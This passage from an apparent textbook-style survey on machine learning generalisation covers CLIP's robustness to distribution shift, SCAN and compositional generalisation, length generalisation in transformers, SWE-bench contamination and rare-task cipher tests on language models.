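| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
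| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories. ImageNet-A contains images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is unusually hard for similar networks such as ResNet-101. But on ImageNetV2, which has neither problem, CLIP's accuracy still dropped only about half as much as ResNet-101's. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) shows that OpenAI's other CLIP models also scored well above the line for ImageNet-trained networks on average across the five shifted sets. At the time, these results were the strongest evidence that pretraining reduces the problem of distribution shift.

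*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed CLIP's robustness advantage on natural shifts but found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models on its other tests, which included synthetic changes to the images.

OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" on ImageNet, like a student who has studied only the questions in past exams. CLIP could not do this because it had not trained on ImageNet. To test the idea, OpenAI used ImageNet's labelled images to train a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but did not raise average accuracy on seven other test sets. Part of what a network learns from ImageNet's training images is therefore useful only for images from the same source. This helps explain why ordinary models are so much less accurate on other images, but it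 does not explain how CLIP learned to recognise a sketch of a dog.

### Five possible causes

CLIP was trained on more images than earlier classifiers, and the images came from a different source. It also learned from captions, using a contrastive loss, which trained it to match each image with its own caption rather than with others, and it used text prompts when classifying. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

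They did not need to test the number of images, because Taori and colleagues had already found that training on random fractions of a dataset changed a network's accuracy but not its effective robustness. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They then trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness as other ImageNet models. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had already been trained on all 400 million captions, made the image model more accurate but did not increase its effective robustness.

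The network trained on full captions classified only 31.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, which weakens the comparison because the result may not hold for models as accurate as CLIP.

A second experiment trained a network without a language model on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. Fang and colleagues first trained the network on the images alone, teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, which gave them rough labels for 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

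Prompts were not the cause either. In more than a hundred tests with different wordings, including random words around the category name, some prompts seemed to increase effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of ordinary images right and 58% of shifted ones. If it guesses among 1,000 categories half of the time, its scores fall to about 35% and 29%, and the drop shrinks from 12 points to 6 although the classifier is worse on both kinds of image. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone also had little or no effect.

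Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training data was more diverse, and that language mattered only indirectly, because captions let developers use varied images without labeling them. Their experiments did not establish what kind of diversity was responsible. Varied photographs might have taught CLIP features that also work for sketches, in which case pretraining does make models more robust to distribution shift. Or the web data might contain many sketches, in which case the test sets that are out-of-distribution for ImageNet models were not out-of-distribution for CLIP.

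### Removing images close to the test sets

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so later researchers worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35% correctly when the closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when the training data contained a copy.

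They therefore retrained CLIP without the web images that most resembled the test images. They used a version of LAION with about 200 million images after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images to it. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely. The remaining web data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

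| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP should get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's advantage was about 36 points before the close copies were removed and 31 points afterwards, so about 85% of it did not depend on them. This is good evidence against contamination in the narrow sense, and it seemed to support the view that large and varied data teach a model more general features.

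However, the procedure left most sketches in place. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs, but not sketches of cats, houses or bicycles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that removing a whole style would require a reliable way to recognise it.

### Removing every drawing

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural image is a photograph, or something close to one, with its fine texture intact. A rendition is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture. The ambiguous group includes collages and images that are mostly text.

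With some of these labels, they trained classifiers to sort the whole collection, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found with the classifiers that at least 6.4% of the web data in the 2023 experiment were still renditions after images close to the test sets had been removed. Several test sets that were supposed to contain only renditions also included photographs, which a model can recognise without being able to generalise across styles, so the researchers cleaned those sets too.

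They then trained CLIP from scratch on three kinds of dataset with 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when its training data contained no renditions. The ratio was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs would not have closed the gap. They concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

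That conclusion is a little too strong for their own results. On test sets of unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. Variety among photographs therefore did make CLIP better at handling new photographs, even without drawings. On renditions, 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance. The researchers also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so some of what it had learned from photographs carried over.

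The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which the natural dataset left out, so clear renditions may not explain all of the difference. But if 2% of the natural dataset was misclassified, it still included about a million images that were not clearly natural, and a perfectly clean dataset might have given an even lower score.

The 2023 and 2024 results can be reconciled. A model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can often recognise a sketch of a dog. In Marcus's terms, the sketch is a new combination of familiar values, so it lies inside the training space. A model trained without any sketches does much worse. Broad pretraining therefore reduced the problem of distribution shift for new photographs, but it helped with drawings mostly by bringing them into the training distribution.

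Variety in the training data may still help a model recognise objects in a style it was never trained on. In 2025 Elias Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and left one style out. They found that the models needed a diverse mixture to recognise objects in the missing style. This makes Mayilvahanan and colleagues' test severe, since its training data contained only one style, though a very broad one. A web-trained model tested on an unfamiliar style has normally been trained on many others.

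### What ten times more data buys

A single training example of a concept is rarely enough for a model to perform well on it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how performance depends on the number of examples. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five pretraining datasets. Most of the concepts were objects, such as "goldfish", but some were scenes or activities, such as "brushing teeth". Because captions often fail to match their images, the researchers counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's name and a separate tagging model also found the concept in the image.

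Across ten CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency n:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ n.

Under this law, a model's accuracy on a concept rises by b points each time the number of training images of that concept grows tenfold. If b is 10 points and a model classifies 30% of the images of a concept correctly after seeing 100 examples, it would reach 40% after 1,000 examples and 50% after 10,000.

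| Examples in pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |

The first 10-point gain takes 900 additional images, and the last takes 90,000. Doubling the number of examples adds only about 3 points (10 × log₁₀ 2).

The law also explains why enlarging a web collection does little for rare concepts. If the collection grows tenfold and its composition stays the same, every concept gains 10 points, and a concept with 100,000 examples stays 30 points ahead of one with 100. The gap does eventually narrow, because the common concept must level off as it approaches 100%, but it narrows slowly. If a concept has 100 examples among 400 million images, a developer would need 4 billion images of the same web data to reach 1,000 examples, but only 900 new images if they searched for that concept specifically, assuming those images are as useful as the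 ones from the web.

Switching to another web dataset would not help much, because Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tended to be rare in all five they studied. They built a test set of rare concepts called "Let It Wag!", and models, including some trained on private data, did considerably worse on it.

The researchers tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more images close to the test images. When they removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets, accuracy fell, but the relation with frequency remained. It also appeared when they used entirely synthetic training data, and in 24 models that generate images from text. It is harder to rule out that rare concepts are difficult for other reasons. Many of the test categories are bird species or aircraft types, which are uncommon on the web and also easy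 to confuse with one another. The correlation therefore does not prove that adding examples of a particular concept would raise accuracy on it by exactly b.

These results are compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding about dataset size, because more data from the same source can raise accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data together.

### How fine-tuning loses the gain

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled images for their own task. This usually makes the model more accurate on similar images, but it can undo part of the benefit of pretraining. In 2021, Anders Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness fell almost steadily as fine-tuning went on.

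Ananya Kumar and colleagues explained in 2022 how this can happen, using a simplified network with two linear layers. The pretrained layer B turns an image x into features Bx, and a new last layer v turns the features into an output v · Bx. If the correct output is y, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes B by

ΔB = −η (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ.

Suppose an image x′ from a different domain has nothing in common with the fine-tuning images, so that x · x′ = 0. The change in its features is ΔB x′, which contains the factor xᵀx′ and is therefore 0. Fine-tuning changes the features of the images it trains on and adjusts the last layer to match, so the last layer no longer fits the features of x′, which haven't changed. Much the same thing happened when Marcus retrained his copying network to reverse even numbers. Real images from different domains overlap, so the effect in a real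 network is less extreme.

In this formula, the size of the change in B depends on the error, v · Bx − y. If the last layer, v, starts with random weights, the errors are large at first and B changes a great deal before v becomes useful. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the last layer first, with the pretrained layers fixed, and then fine-tuned the whole network. The errors were small by then, so the pretrained features changed less. This method was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on average across ten shifted datasets, and about 1 point more accurate on unshifted data.

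CLIP can start with a sensible last layer built from its text prompts, but fine-tuning still pulls it towards the new data. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) w_before + α w_after.

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its two values. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a useless network, because their corresponding units compute different things. Here, the fine-tuned model started from the original one, so corresponding units still compute similar things. The averaged models were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five shifted test sets, and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet. Averaging adds no computation when the model is used, since the result is still a single network, but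 it can only preserve robustness that the model gained in pretraining.

### Broad coverage as a solution

One response to the filtering experiments is that they don't matter to the people who use these models. Someone who needs a program to recognise drawings has no reason to object that it learned from drawings. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. None of the specialised training methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared produced a gain nearly that large. Fang and colleagues similarly argued that researchers had neglected dataset design as a way to make models more robust.

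This is a sound engineering argument. Test sets that were out-of-distribution for earlier models are then a weaker guide to how a model will respond to something new, but that is a problem with the tests. For users, though, the training data has to cover their own images, and web data can lack very simple things. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection from the 1990s. People get 99.75% right, and even a simple linear classifier trained on the digits' pixels did better than CLIP. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in its training data, and they called it naive to hope that a large and varied dataset would make everything in-distribution.

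Much larger datasets have continued to help with uncommon material. In 2025 Xiao Wang and colleagues at Google trained vision-language models on 100 billion pairs of images and text, 250 times as many as CLIP used. Accuracy on common tests centred on Western images had largely stopped improving, but accuracy on tests of cultural diversity still rose noticeably, as did performance in languages with little text on the web. They also found that filtering the data for quality, which usually improves benchmark scores, could remove some of this diversity, so a developer who judges a dataset by those scores may discard images that users outside the West need.

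Training on more web pages helps less with the kinds of images that people rarely put on the web. Roboflow100-VL, a 2025 benchmark by Peter Robicheaux and colleagues, contains 100 datasets for locating objects in images, many of them from specialised fields. On its harder medical datasets, the general-purpose models GroundingDINO and Qwen2.5-VL scored below 2% zero-shot, although such models are good at locating cars and pedestrians. Newer models may do better, but hospitals keep most scans private, so a larger web crawl won't collect them. Robicheaux and colleagues recommended giving the model a few labelled examples along with the written instructions that human annotators receive. This is far less work than assembling a full training set, but it again requires someone to know what kind of images the model will be used on.

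## SCAN: known words in new combinations

Broad pretraining covers more kinds of input, but no collection of text can contain every sentence. Most sentences occur only once even in a very large collection, so a language model constantly receives word combinations absent from its training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to recombine familiar elements systematically and get the right output for the new combination. Critics of connectionism have long argued that networks lack this ability.

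### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

The best-known version of the argument is in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988). It describes human language as systematic, because people who can understand one sentence can also understand others of related structure. Any English speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, because each phrase is learned separately.

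Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the sentences "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" consist of the same parts in different roles. They argued that thoughts must have parts too, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In the networks they considered, a unit that stood for one of these thoughts had no internal parts, and a network could have that unit without having a unit for the other thought.

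Units for roles, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object", would not solve the problem, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would switch on the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if it implemented a symbol-processing computer, but they argued that the symbols would then explain its systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

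Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would wrongly rule out systematicity even in networks that implement a symbol-processing computer, because it made no exception for them. He traced the mistake to the assumption that a pattern of activity across many units behaves like a single unit. A pattern can vary with a word's role. In Elman's simple recurrent network, for example, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce different patterns in the hidden layer. This shows that networks can represent the difference, but not that training will teach them to handle it correctly in new sentences.

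According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that training can produce a systematic network, but can also produce one that recognises "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". They concluded that systematicity in a network would be a lucky accident. Several philosophers answered that a programmer can also write symbolic rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. If neither networks nor symbolic systems guarantee systematicity, experiments are needed to find out which kinds of training produce it.

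### How new a combination has to be

Networks had by then handled many new sentences, but Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, pointed out that sentences can be new to different degrees. A network is weakly systematic if it can process new sentences only when every word has already occurred in training in every grammatical position. It is strongly systematic if it can also process a word in a position where that word never occurred in training. Children seem to be strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

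Hadley applied the distinction to a network by Mark St. John and James McClelland that had correctly interpreted 97% of 250 new sentences. The artificial language had ten nouns, ten verbs and 2,000 possible sentences, and the network trained on 1,750 of them. Each noun filled each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the selection was random. The test therefore showed only weak systematicity. Elman's later simulation with "boy" came closer to testing strong systematicity, but only for one word in a tiny language.

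### Turning commands into actions

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested more modern networks with an artificial language called SCAN. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, with the pair repeated four times.

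The networks were recurrent encoder-decoders, similar to the one Kirov and Cotterell used for the past tense. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions on several splits of the commands into training and test sets. The table gives the accuracy of the best version for each split, averaged over five training runs.

| Split | Commands in training | Example of a test command | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
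| Longer | All that require at most 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice (25 actions) | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | turn left twice | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | jump twice | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. Almost every part of a test command had occurred in the training commands, so the network could recombine pieces it had already seen in similar contexts.

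The split with longer commands also used familiar words, but the networks succeeded mainly on the shortest test sequences, partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented this by supplying the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it was still only 22.8% on commands requiring 48 actions.

### Why "jump twice" is out-of-distribution

In the "jump" split, the training set contains many repetitions of "jump", along with "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but not "jump twice". That command therefore lies outside the support of the training distribution. It lies inside Marcus's training space, since both words appear in training, but the networks still failed on it.

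A person might describe the training examples with the rule

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x),

where x can be any verb. Lake and Baroni noted that, for a learner that represents commands in this way, the training and test distributions are quite similar. "Jump twice" is simply another use of a familiar rule. Whether the shift matters therefore depends partly on what the network has learned, as well as on the data.

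The networks had not learned to treat "jump" like the other verbs. Lake and Baroni measured the cosine similarity between the internal patterns for different commands. The patterns for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but no pattern had a similarity above 0.15 with the one for "jump". The network therefore did not apply to "jump" what it had learned about "twice" from the other verbs.

"Turn left" was much easier because its action also occurs in other commands. "Walk left", for example, becomes LTURN WALK, so the decoder had learned to produce LTURN in many different sequences. Even so, one typical network made a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. It gave the right answer for "jump right and turn left twice" but the wrong one for "jump right and turn left".

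Accuracy improved gradually as the training data included more commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right after training on 8 of them, and 88.4% after training on 32. Needing so many examples of one verb suggests that the network had not learned the general rule for combining verbs with other words.

### Whether the test was fair

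In the training data, "jump" always occurs alone, a real pattern that the network could have learned. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to such patterns. Elman had defended his own network similarly. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which people know from experience.

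*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up that Baroni co-wrote, therefore tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen. For instance, they had to work out "jump around right" after learning "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands. The networks generalised considerably more, but still not systematically. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their mistakes followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised the concern that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so a high score would not be conclusive evidence of it.

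The problem also appeared in translation between natural languages. Lake and Baroni trained an English–French translation network with 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", using an invented adjective, and then tested the word in eight other simple sentences, such as "you are daxy". The network translated one of the eight correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions during training.

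### Practice with changing word meanings

If "jump" always means the same thing during training, a network can store its meaning in the weights without learning how to use a new word. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) prevented this by changing the meanings of words from one task to the next. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network practises many related tasks to get better at learning new ones.

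Each task, or episode, gives the network some study examples and a new instruction in a single input. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, and "dax fep" means three red circles. The correct response to "wif fep" is then three green circles. In the next episode, "fep" may name a colour or reverse the order of the words around it, so the network can lower its error only by inferring the meanings from the examples and combining them.

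Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 such episodes. They then kept the weights fixed and gave it a task with rules excluded from training. Twenty-five people did the same task, responding to 10 new instructions while 14 study examples stayed on the screen.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct responses longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
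| Share of errors that replaced each word with one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like errors in the network's training targets, at about the rate people made them, so the similar accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The network from their most systematic training run got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer, which is better evidence of systematicity.

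The method also worked on SCAN when word meanings varied during training. On the "jump" split, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of test commands wrong, while the one trained on changing meanings got only 0.22% wrong. But the transformer trained on changing meanings got every test command wrong on the split with longer commands.

This difference supports the main objection to the method, that the network learns to handle only the kinds of novelty it was trained on. It had been trained to use new words, so "jump" was no longer unusual, but it had not been trained to produce longer sequences. Lake and Baroni largely agreed, concluding that a new task can contain unfamiliar instructions as long as the task itself comes from the same distribution as the training episodes.

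A reader of Fodor and Pylyshyn may see this as another case of systematicity that training happened to produce, though people also practise. Lake and Baroni noted that children become better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics and programming take years of education. They did not claim that a child learns from anything like 100,000 invented grammars, and their experiment showed only that a standard network can acquire systematicity.

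### Language models on SCAN

Pretraining on web text gives a language model some similar practice, because a text often introduces a name or term and then uses it in new sentences. But based on preliminary tests, Lake and Baroni judged that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4.

The way a user presents the task can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate steps, it got about 16% of SCAN's longer commands right. With least-to-most prompting, the model divides a command into simpler ones and solves those in order, using each answer in the next step. This raised accuracy to at least 99% with 14 worked examples, whereas specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000.

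SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. But the same model failed with a different prompt, so contamination alone probably does not explain its success. People had already worked out how to divide even long, unfamiliar commands into short, familiar steps, and the prompt supplied this important part of the solution.

### Multiplication and the number of steps

Multiplication has the same structure as SCAN's longer commands. The digits and the method stay the same, but larger numbers require more steps. The usual school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products, plus carries and additions. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, its chance of getting them all right falls quickly as n grows.

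| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 91% |
| 5 | 25 | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% |

In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem with many steps. GPT-4, given no worked examples, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. GPT-3, fine-tuned on many problems, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched parts of a calculation to parts they had seen in training, without necessarily learning the general procedure. This would explain why a model can get the last digit of a product right even when the whole answer is wrong, since that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

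### When transformers handle longer inputs

Length can also cause difficulty for a simpler reason. Some transformers get information about token order from a learned vector for each position. If no training example has more than 20 positions, the vector for position 30 keeps its starting value, like the weights from the tenth input in Marcus's copying network.

In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues gave a transformer a vector for each digit's place within its number, which made it easier for the model to line up digits with the same place value. During training they started the count of places at random points, so that the vectors for later places were trained even though the numbers were short. Models trained on additions with up to 20 digits reached as much as 99% accuracy on additions with 100 digits.

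This is a large extrapolation in length, but like Mitchell and Bowers's shared weights, it depended on knowledge the designers had built in. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues suggested a more general explanation, that transformers tend to handle longer inputs when a short program, written in operations that suit a transformer, solves the task at every length. Otherwise, a method that works only for the lengths in training may be easier to learn.

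### Reasoning models, with and without tools

Reasoning models write out long intermediate calculations before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning to reach correct results. They can therefore divide a problem into steps without a special prompt, and check their work. This makes longer problems easier, but an error in any step can still make the answer wrong.

In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested such models on puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

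Alex Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could produce, and that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well. The length limit explains failures at ten discs less well, because a full list of moves is much shorter. But even a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without an error only about 36% of the time, so a wrong list does not show that the model lacks the general method.

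A model that can run its program avoids most of these steps. To multiply two 50-digit numbers, it only has to copy them into a line of code, and the computer calculates the product exactly. This fully solves the problem for someone who needs the product, but it does not show that the network itself can carry out the procedure at any length. It also works only if the model can identify which procedure the problem requires and write it correctly as a program.

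## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

A correct answer from a language model is poor evidence of generalisation if the model saw the same question and answer in training. Companies usually keep the training text of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't check. Even a developer who has the text may struggle to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution. Many researchers have therefore taken a task that models do well, changed one detail and measured how much accuracy falls.

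The text may also leave out part of what has changed. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael distinguish changes that a model can observe from changes it cannot. A model cannot observe information that is missing from the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or information that is lost when the model turns the words into numbers. Suppose 90% of American readers and 40% of British readers consider "quite good" to be praise. If a company's readers change from 80% American to 80% British, the share who read the phrase as praise falls from 80% to 50%, although the text is identical. This is covariate shift if nationality is an input, but otherwise it looks like concept shift, and reweighting the texts cannot correct it. Lin and her co-authors calculate the largest error that omitted information of a given strength could cause,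 but a developer without labels from the new readers has to estimate that strength.

### A coding test with its answers on the web

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how contamination can be mistaken for generalisation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. The projects are public, so the original fixes are on the web.

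OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 wrote an exact fix after seeing a short excerpt from the description. All three had evidently seen at least some of the problems during training.

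The audit also found faults in the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features missing from the description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. For one of these, the tests required an unmentioned setting called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

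About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If nobody could pass these without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score no more than 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains might have reflected better recall of the answers instead of better programming. OpenAI did not estimate how much of any model's score came from memory, but it stopped reporting scores on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

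### The same cipher with common and rare shifts

Altering a task can reveal whether a model has learned a general method. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Moving each letter back that many places decodes the message, and this method works for all 25 possible shifts.

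Some shift ciphers are more common on the web than others. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift to use, gave it one example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from news articles. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. With every other shift it got less than 3%, including 2% with a shift of 2.

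They found similar gaps in other tasks.

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rarer task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers served as a control for sorting words alphabetically. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order were about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%, which makes it less likely that reversing an order is hard in itself.

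Rare ciphers occur on the web, so they are within the support of the training distribution. As Storkey argued about covariate shift, frequency should not matter if a model gives the right answer everywhere. But GPT-4's accuracy depended on how often each cipher shift occurred on the web, so it had apparently not learned one method for all of them. CLIP's accuracy similarly depended on how often a concept appeared in its training data.

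### Likely and unlikely answers

The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences with some words replaced and the order shuffled. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word in an ordinary sentence so that the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

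Bayes' rule gives a simple explanation:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the model's imperfect decoding of the cipher favours "owl" by 20 to 1, but ordinary English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1 at that point in the sentence. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 for "own". A model that decoded the cipher perfectly would rule out "own" because its letters do not match. Favouring the word that is more likely in ordinary English helps to correct typing errors but does harm when the unusual word is intentional.

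In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It got 100% of the first-letter tasks and 99.9% of the second-letter tasks right. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13 when the answers were unlikely, although it did about equally well on both when the answers were likely.

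Although o1-preview scored almost the same on the first-letter and second-letter tasks, it produced far more text before answering in the second-letter task. Training a model to reason had therefore greatly reduced the effect of task frequency but not removed it. McCoy and colleagues suggested, as one remedy, letting models run code, since a short program can decode any sentence with any shift.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

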